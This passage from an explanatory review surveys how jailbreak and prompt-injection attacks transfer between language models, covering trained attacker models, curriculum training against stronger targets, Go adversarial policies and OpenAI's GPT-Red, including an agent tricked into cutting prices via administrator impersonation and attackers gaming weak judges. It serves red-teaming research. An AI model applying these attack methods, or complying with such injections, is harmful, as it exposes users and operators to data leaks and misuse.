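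Successive versions of the same model show the same pattern. The FAR.AI expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. On Google's models, 45% of the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' collection worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a slight disadvantage because participants had developed some of the attacks on it, but there were at most 369 of these, and excluding them could lower its rate only to about 36%.

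Testers can still adapt attacks that have stopped working. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play prompts, succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. TAP, a method that explores several lines of attack and pursues the promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

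These results are compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. TAP may need a different prompt for each request it gets a model to comply with, while a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in a domain. A model can therefore resist every ready-made attack in a large collection and still comply with one request in twenty when an attacker keeps adjusting the prompt.

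A model can also be less resistant to a tactic than its predecessor. Franco tested PAP, in which an attacker model rewrites the request persuasively without feedback from the target. PAP succeeded on 3.0% of requests for Opus 4.8, 0.4% for Fable 5 and 7.6% for the newer Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate rose from 5.0% on Fable 5 to 8.8% on Fable 5.1.

Part of the increase may come from the newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. But the three models were also weak on different topics. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests, such as exploits and ransomware, which both Fable models resisted almost completely. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, where persuasion worked 46% of the time, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. A tester who moved from one of these models to the next and tried only the topics that had worked before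 would have missed many of the new weaknesses.

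## Attackers trained on one model and used on another

Like TAP, a trained attacker can write new prompts for each target. Its developers train it against one model, and some of what it learns may also work on others.

### The training loop

The attacker is usually a small language model. In each round of training, it receives a goal, such as a harmful request that the target model should refuse, and writes an attack prompt. The target replies, and a judge, often another language model, scores the reply. The training program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely, but leaves the target's weights unchanged.

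Many training programs have the attacker make several attempts at the same goal and compare the scores. If attempt i scores rᵢ, and the group has mean score r̄ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's "advantage" is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Suppose the attacker writes ten prompts. Two succeed and score 1, and the other eight fail and score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +2 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The program makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones and less likely to write prompts like the failed ones. If all ten prompts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

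Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. If each prompt has probability s of succeeding, the chance that a group of K prompts contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten prompts per group, about one group in ten is useful when s is 1%, but only one in a thousand when s is 0.01%. An attacker therefore can't easily learn from a target it almost never breaks. Its developers have to train it on an easier target first and hope the skill transfers.

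### Replaying old attacks and writing new ones

The simplest way to reuse a trained attacker is to replay its finished prompts on another model. This transfers the attack inputs that training produced, not the attacker itself. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replayed prompts that had worked on Qwen3-8B. They succeeded 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 18.7% and 27.3% for prompts from PAIR.

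Testers can instead keep the attacker's weights fixed and have it write new prompts for the new target. How much this differs from replay depends on the attacker's input. Yin and colleagues' attacker is given the user's task and the action it has to trigger, but nothing about the target, so it writes the same kinds of prompt for every model. An attacker that holds a conversation is given the target's replies and can adapt its next prompts to them.

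A third option is to continue training the attacker on the new target. A high success rate after further training shows that the attacker was a useful starting point, but not that its original attacks transferred.

### A weakness that Go programs share

The clearest comparison of these options comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wins are unambiguous, so there are no judge errors. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. They trained their adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

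The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. After they blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained again, the new adversary found a different weakness. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it does not win by playing Go well.

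The adversary trained against KataGo, used unchanged, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win almost no games against such programs. It was also at a disadvantage because it plans its moves by predicting its opponent's replies, and it was still predicting KataGo's.

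The tactic transferred far better than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero. Other people later used the tactic against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Leela Zero was therefore much more exploitable than the adversary's 6.1% win rate suggests. A person could adapt the tactic to the opponent, while the adversary kept playing as it had against KataGo.

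### Defences against the Go attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The old adversary then stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was a new program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use.

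| Target | Wins for the original adversary | Wins after further training |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, trained on attack positions | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| Vision-transformer program | 2.5% | 78% |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Not tested |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Not tested |

The further-trained adversaries faced a harder test. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move against them instead of 32, and the vision-transformer program examined 65,536 instead of 512. A defender who tested against only the old adversary would have concluded that both programs were nearly safe.

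Tseng and colleagues also retrained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one still won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. The adversary won much less often when KataGo searched more deeply, so the defence had some effect.

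The vision-transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to judge ring-shaped groups correctly. But further training doesn't always find the same weakness again. One adversary trained against a defended KataGo won 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones. A tester has to check how the adversary wins, as well as how often, before concluding that two programs share a flaw.

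### Training on one language model

Transfer between language models can be far more complete, and also far more uneven. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, trained attackers to jailbreak leading models in *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents* (2025). With training only on GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the success rates on other models were:

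| Model tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% |
| GPT-5-main | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% |

The attacker did very well on Google's model but almost never broke OpenAI's, so sharing a developer evidently does not guarantee transfer. Its results also differed between the two Claude models. Transluce's summary combines figures from training with two types of reward, so its headline success rates do not all describe the same training method.

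Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, used hierarchical reinforcement learning to train an attacker for longer conversations. A high-level model chooses an approach for the next message, such as a persona, and a low-level model writes the message. The high-level model's reward is the harmfulness of the target's reply minus the harmfulness of the attacker's message, which encourages messages that look innocent but draw out harmful answers.

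One attacker was trained against a model with 8 billion weights and then tested against larger ones. In conversations of up to 30 turns, it succeeded on 95.0% of one set of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, 86.5% against Llama-3.1-70B and 55.0% against GPT-4o, where the best other method reached 35.3%. In a five-turn test, it succeeded on 62.5% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 41.0% against GPT-5.4-mini, where the best other method reached 20.0%.

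Training made a large difference on the 8B model. In a version of the five-turn test where the target saw only the latest message, the untrained system succeeded 2.1% of the time and the trained one 75.2%. Training only the high-level model gave a rate of 40.7%, and training only the low-level one gave 47.0%, so choosing an approach and wording the message both mattered. Belaire and colleagues did not report the untrained system's results on GPT-4o or GPT-5.4-mini, so how much training helped against those models is unknown.

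Other studies found both strong and weak transfer. In *MJ* (2026), an attacker trained against Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well on average against models it had not trained on, and it transferred better when built on a stronger model. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker on Qwen2.5 to manipulate other AI agents in conversation. The attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash but did much worse against model families with more cautious safety training.

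### Training on several targets

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined why an attacker trained on one model may do poorly on another. The attacker, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, had up to five turns to jailbreak each target. After training on GPT-oss-20b, it succeeded on 56.0% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.7% after training directly on that Llama model and 23.1% without training. Training on GPT-oss-20b therefore produced about 58% of the gain from direct training (33 of 57 percentage points).

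Part of what the attacker learned was specific to its target. Qwen2.5-7B often complied later in a conversation after refusing in the first or second turn, but GPT-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker trained on Qwen2.5-7B can therefore be direct at the start, while one trained on GPT-oss-20b has to begin more cautiously.

He and colleagues then trained one attacker on both GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over three sets of requests, it succeeded 89.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a model it had not trained on. This was almost as often as the attacker trained directly on Qwen2.5-7B, which succeeded 90.9% of the time. Zou and colleagues had used the same idea when they optimised suffixes on several models at once.

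The mixed attacker also broke GPT-4o on 96.7% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93.1%, although it had five attempts per request and a different judge scored the results. The main results may also be biased because the classifier that scored the final test had supplied the reward during training, so the attacker could have learned to exploit its mistakes. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges, their method still outperformed its rivals.

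### Working up to a strong model

Training on several models in sequence can also solve the cold-start problem. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, to write prompt injections. The targets operated simulated software, and an attack succeeded if the target carried out the injected task. Training directly on either of two strong OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, produced no successes. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of ten prompts worked.

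| Models used for training, in order | Final model tested | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.0% |

Each stage of training depends on the attacker from the previous stage sometimes succeeding against the new model. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano could already break GPT-5.6-Luna occasionally, so it had some successes to learn from. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini had become good at breaking that older model but had learned almost nothing that worked on GPT-5.6-Luna. Before each stage, the researchers ran a small test to see whether the current attacker ever succeeded against the next model.

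They then used the final attacker, without further training, on six models it had not attacked before. One was a Qwen model trained with SecOPD, a defence against adaptive prompt injections.

| Target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
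| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The untrained attacker never succeeded on five of the six new targets and had a success rate of only 0.2% on the sixth, Muse Spark 1.2, so almost all of the trained attacker's success on them came from training. The trained attacker did better on three of the new targets than on GPT-5.6-Terra, probably because those three are more vulnerable.

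The two columns also show that success was concentrated in certain test cases. If every attempt on GPT-5.6-Terra had an independent 18.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 87% of the time. The actual rate was 45.0%, so the attacker must break some cases often and others rarely or never. More attempts with the same attacker would probably add less than the per-attempt rate suggests.

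Further training on Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. It also raised the rate on the newer Muse Spark 1.3 from 22.0% to 73.9%, even though Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection. An attacker tuned to one release can therefore still be useful on the next. Yin and colleagues mention one other trained attacker that has reportedly broken frontier models, OpenAI's internal GPT-Red.

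### Learning which attacks to request

Some systems keep the attacker's weights fixed and train only a small program that selects what the attacker tries. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. A selector with 2,201 weights chooses a request and a tactic, and an ordinary language model turns them into an attack. After each result, the selector updates its estimate of which combinations work.

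This is a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It balances trying new combinations against repeating those that have succeeded. Zymet and colleagues trained a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive version, which concentrates on what has worked. They trained each version on Mistral-7B and on Llama-3-70B, then tested each trained attacker on the other model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

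| Target and version | Random choice | Trained on the other model | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, cautious | 25.2% | 31.2% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, cautious | 8.8% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The transferred selector beat random choice in all four cases. For the aggressive version, 96% of the gain over random choice carried over from Llama to Mistral, but only 46% from Mistral to Llama. Zymet and colleagues compare the raw success rates instead, which gives 98% and 56%.

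The comparison somewhat favours the transferred selectors. They had finished 10,000 rounds of training before the test began, while the rates for selectors trained on the target include their early, less informed choices. This could explain why the cautious selector did better on Llama after training on Mistral than after training on Llama.

The selector also chooses the harmful request, so it can raise its success rate by favouring topics where both models have weak safeguards. The aggressive version narrowed its range of requests while still using many different tactics. Some of the transfer may therefore come from learning which topics are easy to attack. Testing both models on the same fixed list of requests would show how much of the transfer comes from the choice of tactic.

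### The gap in capability between attacker and target

The success of these small attackers seems to conflict with a large study of untrained ones. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to write jailbreaks, and ran four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts each. For each pair, they kept the best method's result. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

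More capable models were better attackers, and more capable targets were harder to break. To describe the gap between an attacker's score a and a target's score t, they used:

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The log-odds of a successful attack change roughly in a straight line with this gap, which gives an S-shaped curve for the success rate itself. The median curve across targets is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

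Here p is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. The curve predicts that an attacker that scores 62%, about as high as the best in the study, would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, on 31% against an equally capable target, and on 5% against a target that scores 85%. An attacker that scores 40% would succeed on about 1% of requests against the 85% target.

The evidence is stronger for the attacker's side of this relationship than for the target's. Each curve compares many attackers on one target, so the target's defences stay the same. Comparisons between targets are harder to interpret because more capable models may also be newer and have better safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, which shows that defences matter separately from capability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that unusually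 cautious safety training explains this.

### Whether training explains the success of small attackers

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not apply to specially trained attackers, because training can improve a model's ability to attack without improving its MMLU-Pro score. Results from He and colleagues support this. Their trained attacker had only 3 billion weights but succeeded 85.0% of the time on average against the models it had trained on. X-Teaming, a method that used the much more capable GPT-4o without training it to attack, averaged 38.4% on the same models.

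Training is therefore a plausible reason why Transluce's attacker, with 8 billion weights, could break leading models of 2025. After training, Yin and colleagues' even smaller attacker went from almost no successes to many on models it had not trained on, although its task was prompt injection, which the capability curve does not cover. Highly capable models can also succeed without special training. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* reports that reasoning models given only written instructions had an overall success rate of 97% across its combinations of attacker and target.

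Training may help partly by making the attacker refuse less often. Ordinary chat models often decline to help with red-teaming, which is why Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from theirs. Belaire and colleagues started from a standard Llama chat model, so its 2.1% success rate before training could partly reflect refusals to write attacks. Refusals are unlikely to explain the whole benefit, though. The attacker used by He and colleagues succeeded 29.0% of the time without training, so it was already writing usable attacks, and training still almost tripled its success rate.

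The same kind of attacker had a success rate of 89% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% against Claude Opus 4.1. Neither training nor the capability gap explains this difference. Both targets were leading models, so their defences probably account for much of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest model to break in the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed.

Panfilov and colleagues also note that attackers trained on one target have often transferred poorly to newer models. The results on GPT-6-Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 are exceptions, possibly because of the choice of training targets. Yin and colleagues' final attacker had learned to break a strong, recent model, while the one first trained on GPT-4o-mini had almost no success against GPT-5.6-Luna, even after further training on that model.

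## Trained attackers facing new goals and new settings

The attackers in the previous section mostly kept the same task and changed only their target, but a tester's task changes too. An attacker transfers across goals if it can cause a kind of failure it never trained on, as when one trained to draw out insults also draws out malware. It transfers across settings if it still works when the target has new tools, a new interface or new tasks. For example, an attacker trained on agents that read email might succeed against one that writes software.

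Goals and settings can be more or less new. Asking for a different insult gives a new test case but hardly a new goal, and an attacker's high success rate on such cases is weak evidence of how well it would elicit malware.

### Giving the attacker its goal as an input

Many trained attackers cannot be given a new goal. A classifier of harmful content rewards them for any harmful reply they draw out, so they can settle on the easiest kind. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that such an attacker might end up producing only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise many other kinds of harmful content.

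In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) made the goal part of the attacker's input. Their attacker, called an investigator, receives a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt meant to produce it in the target. The description can be an exact string or a rubric, which consists of a question about the reply and the desired answer. The question in one rubric is whether the reply supports the false claim that matadors use red capes because the colour angers bulls.

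For an exact string y, the investigator's average reward is:

R = E[log p_m(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt the investigator writes, and p_m(y | x) is the probability that the target m replies with y. GCG also searches for inputs that make a chosen text likely, but it starts a new search for each text. The investigator does most of its searching during training and can then write prompts for a new goal with little additional compute.

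Li and colleagues made training data by collecting replies to known prompts, which is easier than finding a prompt that leads to a given reply. For jailbreaks, they sent about 110,000 real user prompts to the target, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from the reply. They then had it write several prompts for each goal and trained it to favor the ones that made the desired reply more likely. For rubrics, one model proposes a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and a second searches for a prompt that produces that reply.

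The table gives the share of goals on which at least one of 25 prompts worked.

| Kind of goal | Before preference training | After the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 2.6% | 97.7% |
| Harmful requests | 42% | 98% |
| Common misconceptions | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Symptoms of mental disorders | 75.5% | 80.7% |

The misconceptions come closest to a test of transfer across goals. Before preference training, that investigator had learned only from ordinary conversations and rubrics about them, yet it already got Llama to endorse most of the misconceptions. However, Li and colleagues compared it only with other versions of itself, so it is unclear how often Llama would have endorsed them if asked directly.

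The jailbreak results are weaker evidence about new goals. Li and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each kind of goal, and a language model wrote the 5,000 practice goals for jailbreaks by imitating items from the test set. Success in the mental disorder results does not mean that the target has the tendency itself, because the prompts in the published examples ask it to write from the perspective of someone with the problem.

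Li and colleagues also replayed their jailbreak prompts on other models. With 25 prompts per request, they succeeded on 98% of requests for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 16% or 28% for GPT-4o, depending on which part of the conversation held the prompt. But the real user prompts in the training data may have included jailbreaks written by people. When they trained the investigator on synthetic conversations instead, it still succeeded on every request against the model it was trained to attack, but the rates fell to 0% on Claude and to 0% or 8% on GPT-4o. So people may have invented many of the tactics that transferred to other developers' models.

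### Goals left out of training

Padmakumar and colleagues tested transfer across goals more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models with 15 goals, most of which involved eliciting offensive text such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-out goals mostly involved code, such as malware and programs that import nonexistent software packages. Both sets came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models.

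The attacker's goal is written in plain language. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, expands each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The attacker is given the goal with one example and one disguise. A judge model uses the questions to decide whether the attack worked, and the attacker receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. Qwen3-235B can produce this material for almost any goal, so nobody has to build a specialised judge before training.

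Training raised average success from 34% to 85% on the trained goals, but only from 21% to 29% on held-out goals. About a sixth of the gain carried over (8.5 of 51.1 percentage points). The untrained attacker received the same detailed inputs, so the comparison accounts for the larger model's help.

Another saved version of the attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Google's Gemma-3-12b, reached 38% on the held-out goals. Using that version would make the carry-over about a third, but a tester facing an unfamiliar goal would have to choose a version by its performance on trained goals. Padmakumar and colleagues chose their overall best version this way, and it scored 29%.

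The two sets of goals also had different judges. For the trained goals, a language model answered the same kind of questions that had supplied the reward during training. For the held-out goals, the researchers used garak's detectors, which rely on text patterns and other fixed rules. The attacker therefore couldn't score well on the held-out goals by exploiting a judge it had trained with, but the detectors also made errors. The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, and it missed some code in Python and PowerShell.

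On some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero. Qwen3-235B had changed the details of those goals so much that the attackers were aiming for something the detector did not check for. These problems may have exaggerated the difference between 85% and 29%. Scoring both sets of goals with both kinds of judge would show by how much.

Longer training seems to have helped mainly with the trained goals. Success on those goals was highest after three epochs (passes through the training prompts), but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker began to overfit after the first epoch. A developer who measured success only on the trained goals would have missed this and kept training.

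### How GPT-Red trains against its defenders

OpenAI has trained on a much wider range of goals and settings. In 2025, it was already using reinforcement learning to find attacks on one product, its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Its later attacker, GPT-Red, covers many kinds of agent, and OpenAI trained it mainly for prompt injection (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

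GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It learned through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Each round has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting files.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the attack.
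3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not control.
4. The program puts the attack in an allowed place, such as an email or a web page, and the defender continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The program then adjusts the weights of both.

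OpenAI made the training scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its ordinary models. The scenarios cover web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and operating a computer through screenshots. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

Smaller experiments suggest why OpenAI trained both the attacker and the defender. As self-play continued, the attacker became better at breaking almost every saved version of the defender, old and new, so it was not just adapting to its latest opponent. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well against its training target but worse against other models, and it was more likely to repeat the same kind of attack.

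### Why narrow training produces narrow attacks

If one trick keeps earning the full reward, reinforcement learning does not push an attacker to learn another. Some of Li and colleagues' investigators learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text. To get more variety, the researchers trained several investigators in turn and penalised each for writing prompts that earlier ones would have written:

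score = log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_prev(x | y)

The second term contains the probability that the earlier investigators would write prompt x for goal y, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt works 90% of the time, and the earlier investigators would write it half the time, so it scores −0.11 + 0.35 = 0.24. A new prompt works only 50% of the time, but they would write it once in a thousand tries, so it scores −0.69 + 3.45 = 2.76 and training favours it. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised success on the misconceptions to 93%, although this tripled the attempts to 75.

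Training on a single goal caused a similar problem for Padmakumar and colleagues. In an early experiment, they trained an attacker only to draw out malware, with garak's detector as the judge. The attacker learned to make vague requests for harmless-sounding scripts, which counted as successes because the detector only checked for code. The researchers saw little of this behavior after training on 15 goals with a language model as judge. The attacks still became slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs but made training collapse in others.

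The number of defenders mattered for GPT-Red. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Suppose, for example, that one trick always breaks three of nine defenders and never the other six. An attacker that trains against only one of those three can earn the full reward by always using the trick. If it trains against all nine, the trick works only a third of the time, and the attacker can earn more by testing each defender and choosing an attack that works on it.

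Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker found ways to break all nine, but attacks made for one defender often failed against the other eight. Testing those eight only by replaying finished attacks would have underestimated how vulnerable they were, as happened with the Go program Leela Zero.

Some of the failures may have been due to chance. The attacker had trained against all nine defenders, so the experiment shows that it could tailor its attacks to those models, but not that it could do so for a new one.

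### New scenarios and a working vending machine

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 using scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The goals and environments differed from those in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

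GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better once it could test attacks on the target and revise them, so part of GPT-Red's advantage over people probably comes from repeated testing. GPT-Red still succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tests, which shows that training helped as well.

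The comparison with people has limits. The testing tool can return everything the target did, along with the target's token probabilities, which outsiders attacking a commercial model rarely get. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The scenarios were new, but GPT-Red may have already trained against the target, because its training covered OpenAI's earlier models.

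In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten held-out tasks. The attackers used an unfamiliar interface that let them choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones. The researchers ran each attacker three times, which is a small sample but enough to show that the result was not a single lucky run.

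The most realistic test involved an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack, a messaging service that was not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red first practised on a close simulation of the real system. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. For the price change, it impersonated a trusted administrator.

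These attacks transferred from a simulation to a working product, a kind of transfer few other studies have tested. An outside attacker would usually have a less accurate simulation or none. Results from one vending machine are also not enough to estimate how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, then tested how well the new model resisted attacks. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out some collections of tasks and all coding-agent tasks.

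| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out tasks and coding agents | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Planted fake reasoning in chat | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's prompt injections in chat | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for the competition | None succeeded |

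The under-4% figure is a share of attempts, so it is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. The range in the first row probably understates the model's resistance somewhat, because some test cases have ambiguous or wrong labels and no model could score perfectly on them. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities, which is evidence that GPT-5.6 did not become more resistant only by refusing more requests.

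GPT-5.6 could have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style without becoming much more resistant to other attackers. The human attacks are the best evidence against this, because people wrote them independently of GPT-Red. The only apparent success among them was a grading error. But these attacks were written for older models, and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6.

Adaptation can matter a great deal, as it did for the Go adversaries that were trained further. Yin and colleagues' attacker learned to break two models from the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra. The scenarios were different, and these results may not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in OpenAI's announcement. But they suggest that a model that resists GPT-Red may still be vulnerable to a different trained attacker.

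### Missing tests on other failures and other developers' models

OpenAI has since added self-replication as a goal. In September 2026, it disclosed prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its output, such as an email or file, where another agent might read them. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that OpenAI observed this only in simulations, and that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

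OpenAI had made self-copying an explicit objective, so this example does not demonstrate transfer to an untrained goal. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an attacker like GPT-Red, built on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file cases. GPT-5.5, working as a coding agent, found a more complicated case in Slack. Developers can therefore extend this kind of attacker by training it on more goals, but a capable general model may also find new kinds of failure without that training.

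The held-out results for GPT-Red all concern prompt injection. Its training included some jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and image-based attacks, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less practice with these. Even if GPT-Red often succeeds at making agents leak files, it may not be able to get a model to give dangerous instructions, state falsehoods or flatter its users. These goals may require different tactics, and success is often harder to judge. Padmakumar and colleagues' much smaller attacker lost most of its gains when its goals changed from offensive text to code. GPT-Red's broader training might reduce that loss, but it would have to be tested on such goals to find out by how much.

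Evidence on other developers' models is also missing. Wallace and colleagues identify only OpenAI models as targets, and neither they nor OpenAI names the model behind the vending machine. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This is evidence of transfer between one developer's models, which may share training data and safety methods.

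Results from other trained attackers do not establish how GPT-Red would perform elsewhere. The attackers from Transluce and from Yin and colleagues also finished their training on OpenAI models, and their success against other developers' models varied widely.

The missing test would run GPT-Red, with its weights fixed, against recent Claude and Gemini models in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.5 would need the same testing tool and number of attempts, so that researchers could separate what GPT-Red learned in training from what any capable model can find by trial and error. Outside researchers cannot easily run this test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

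## Fuzzing strategies across programs and language models

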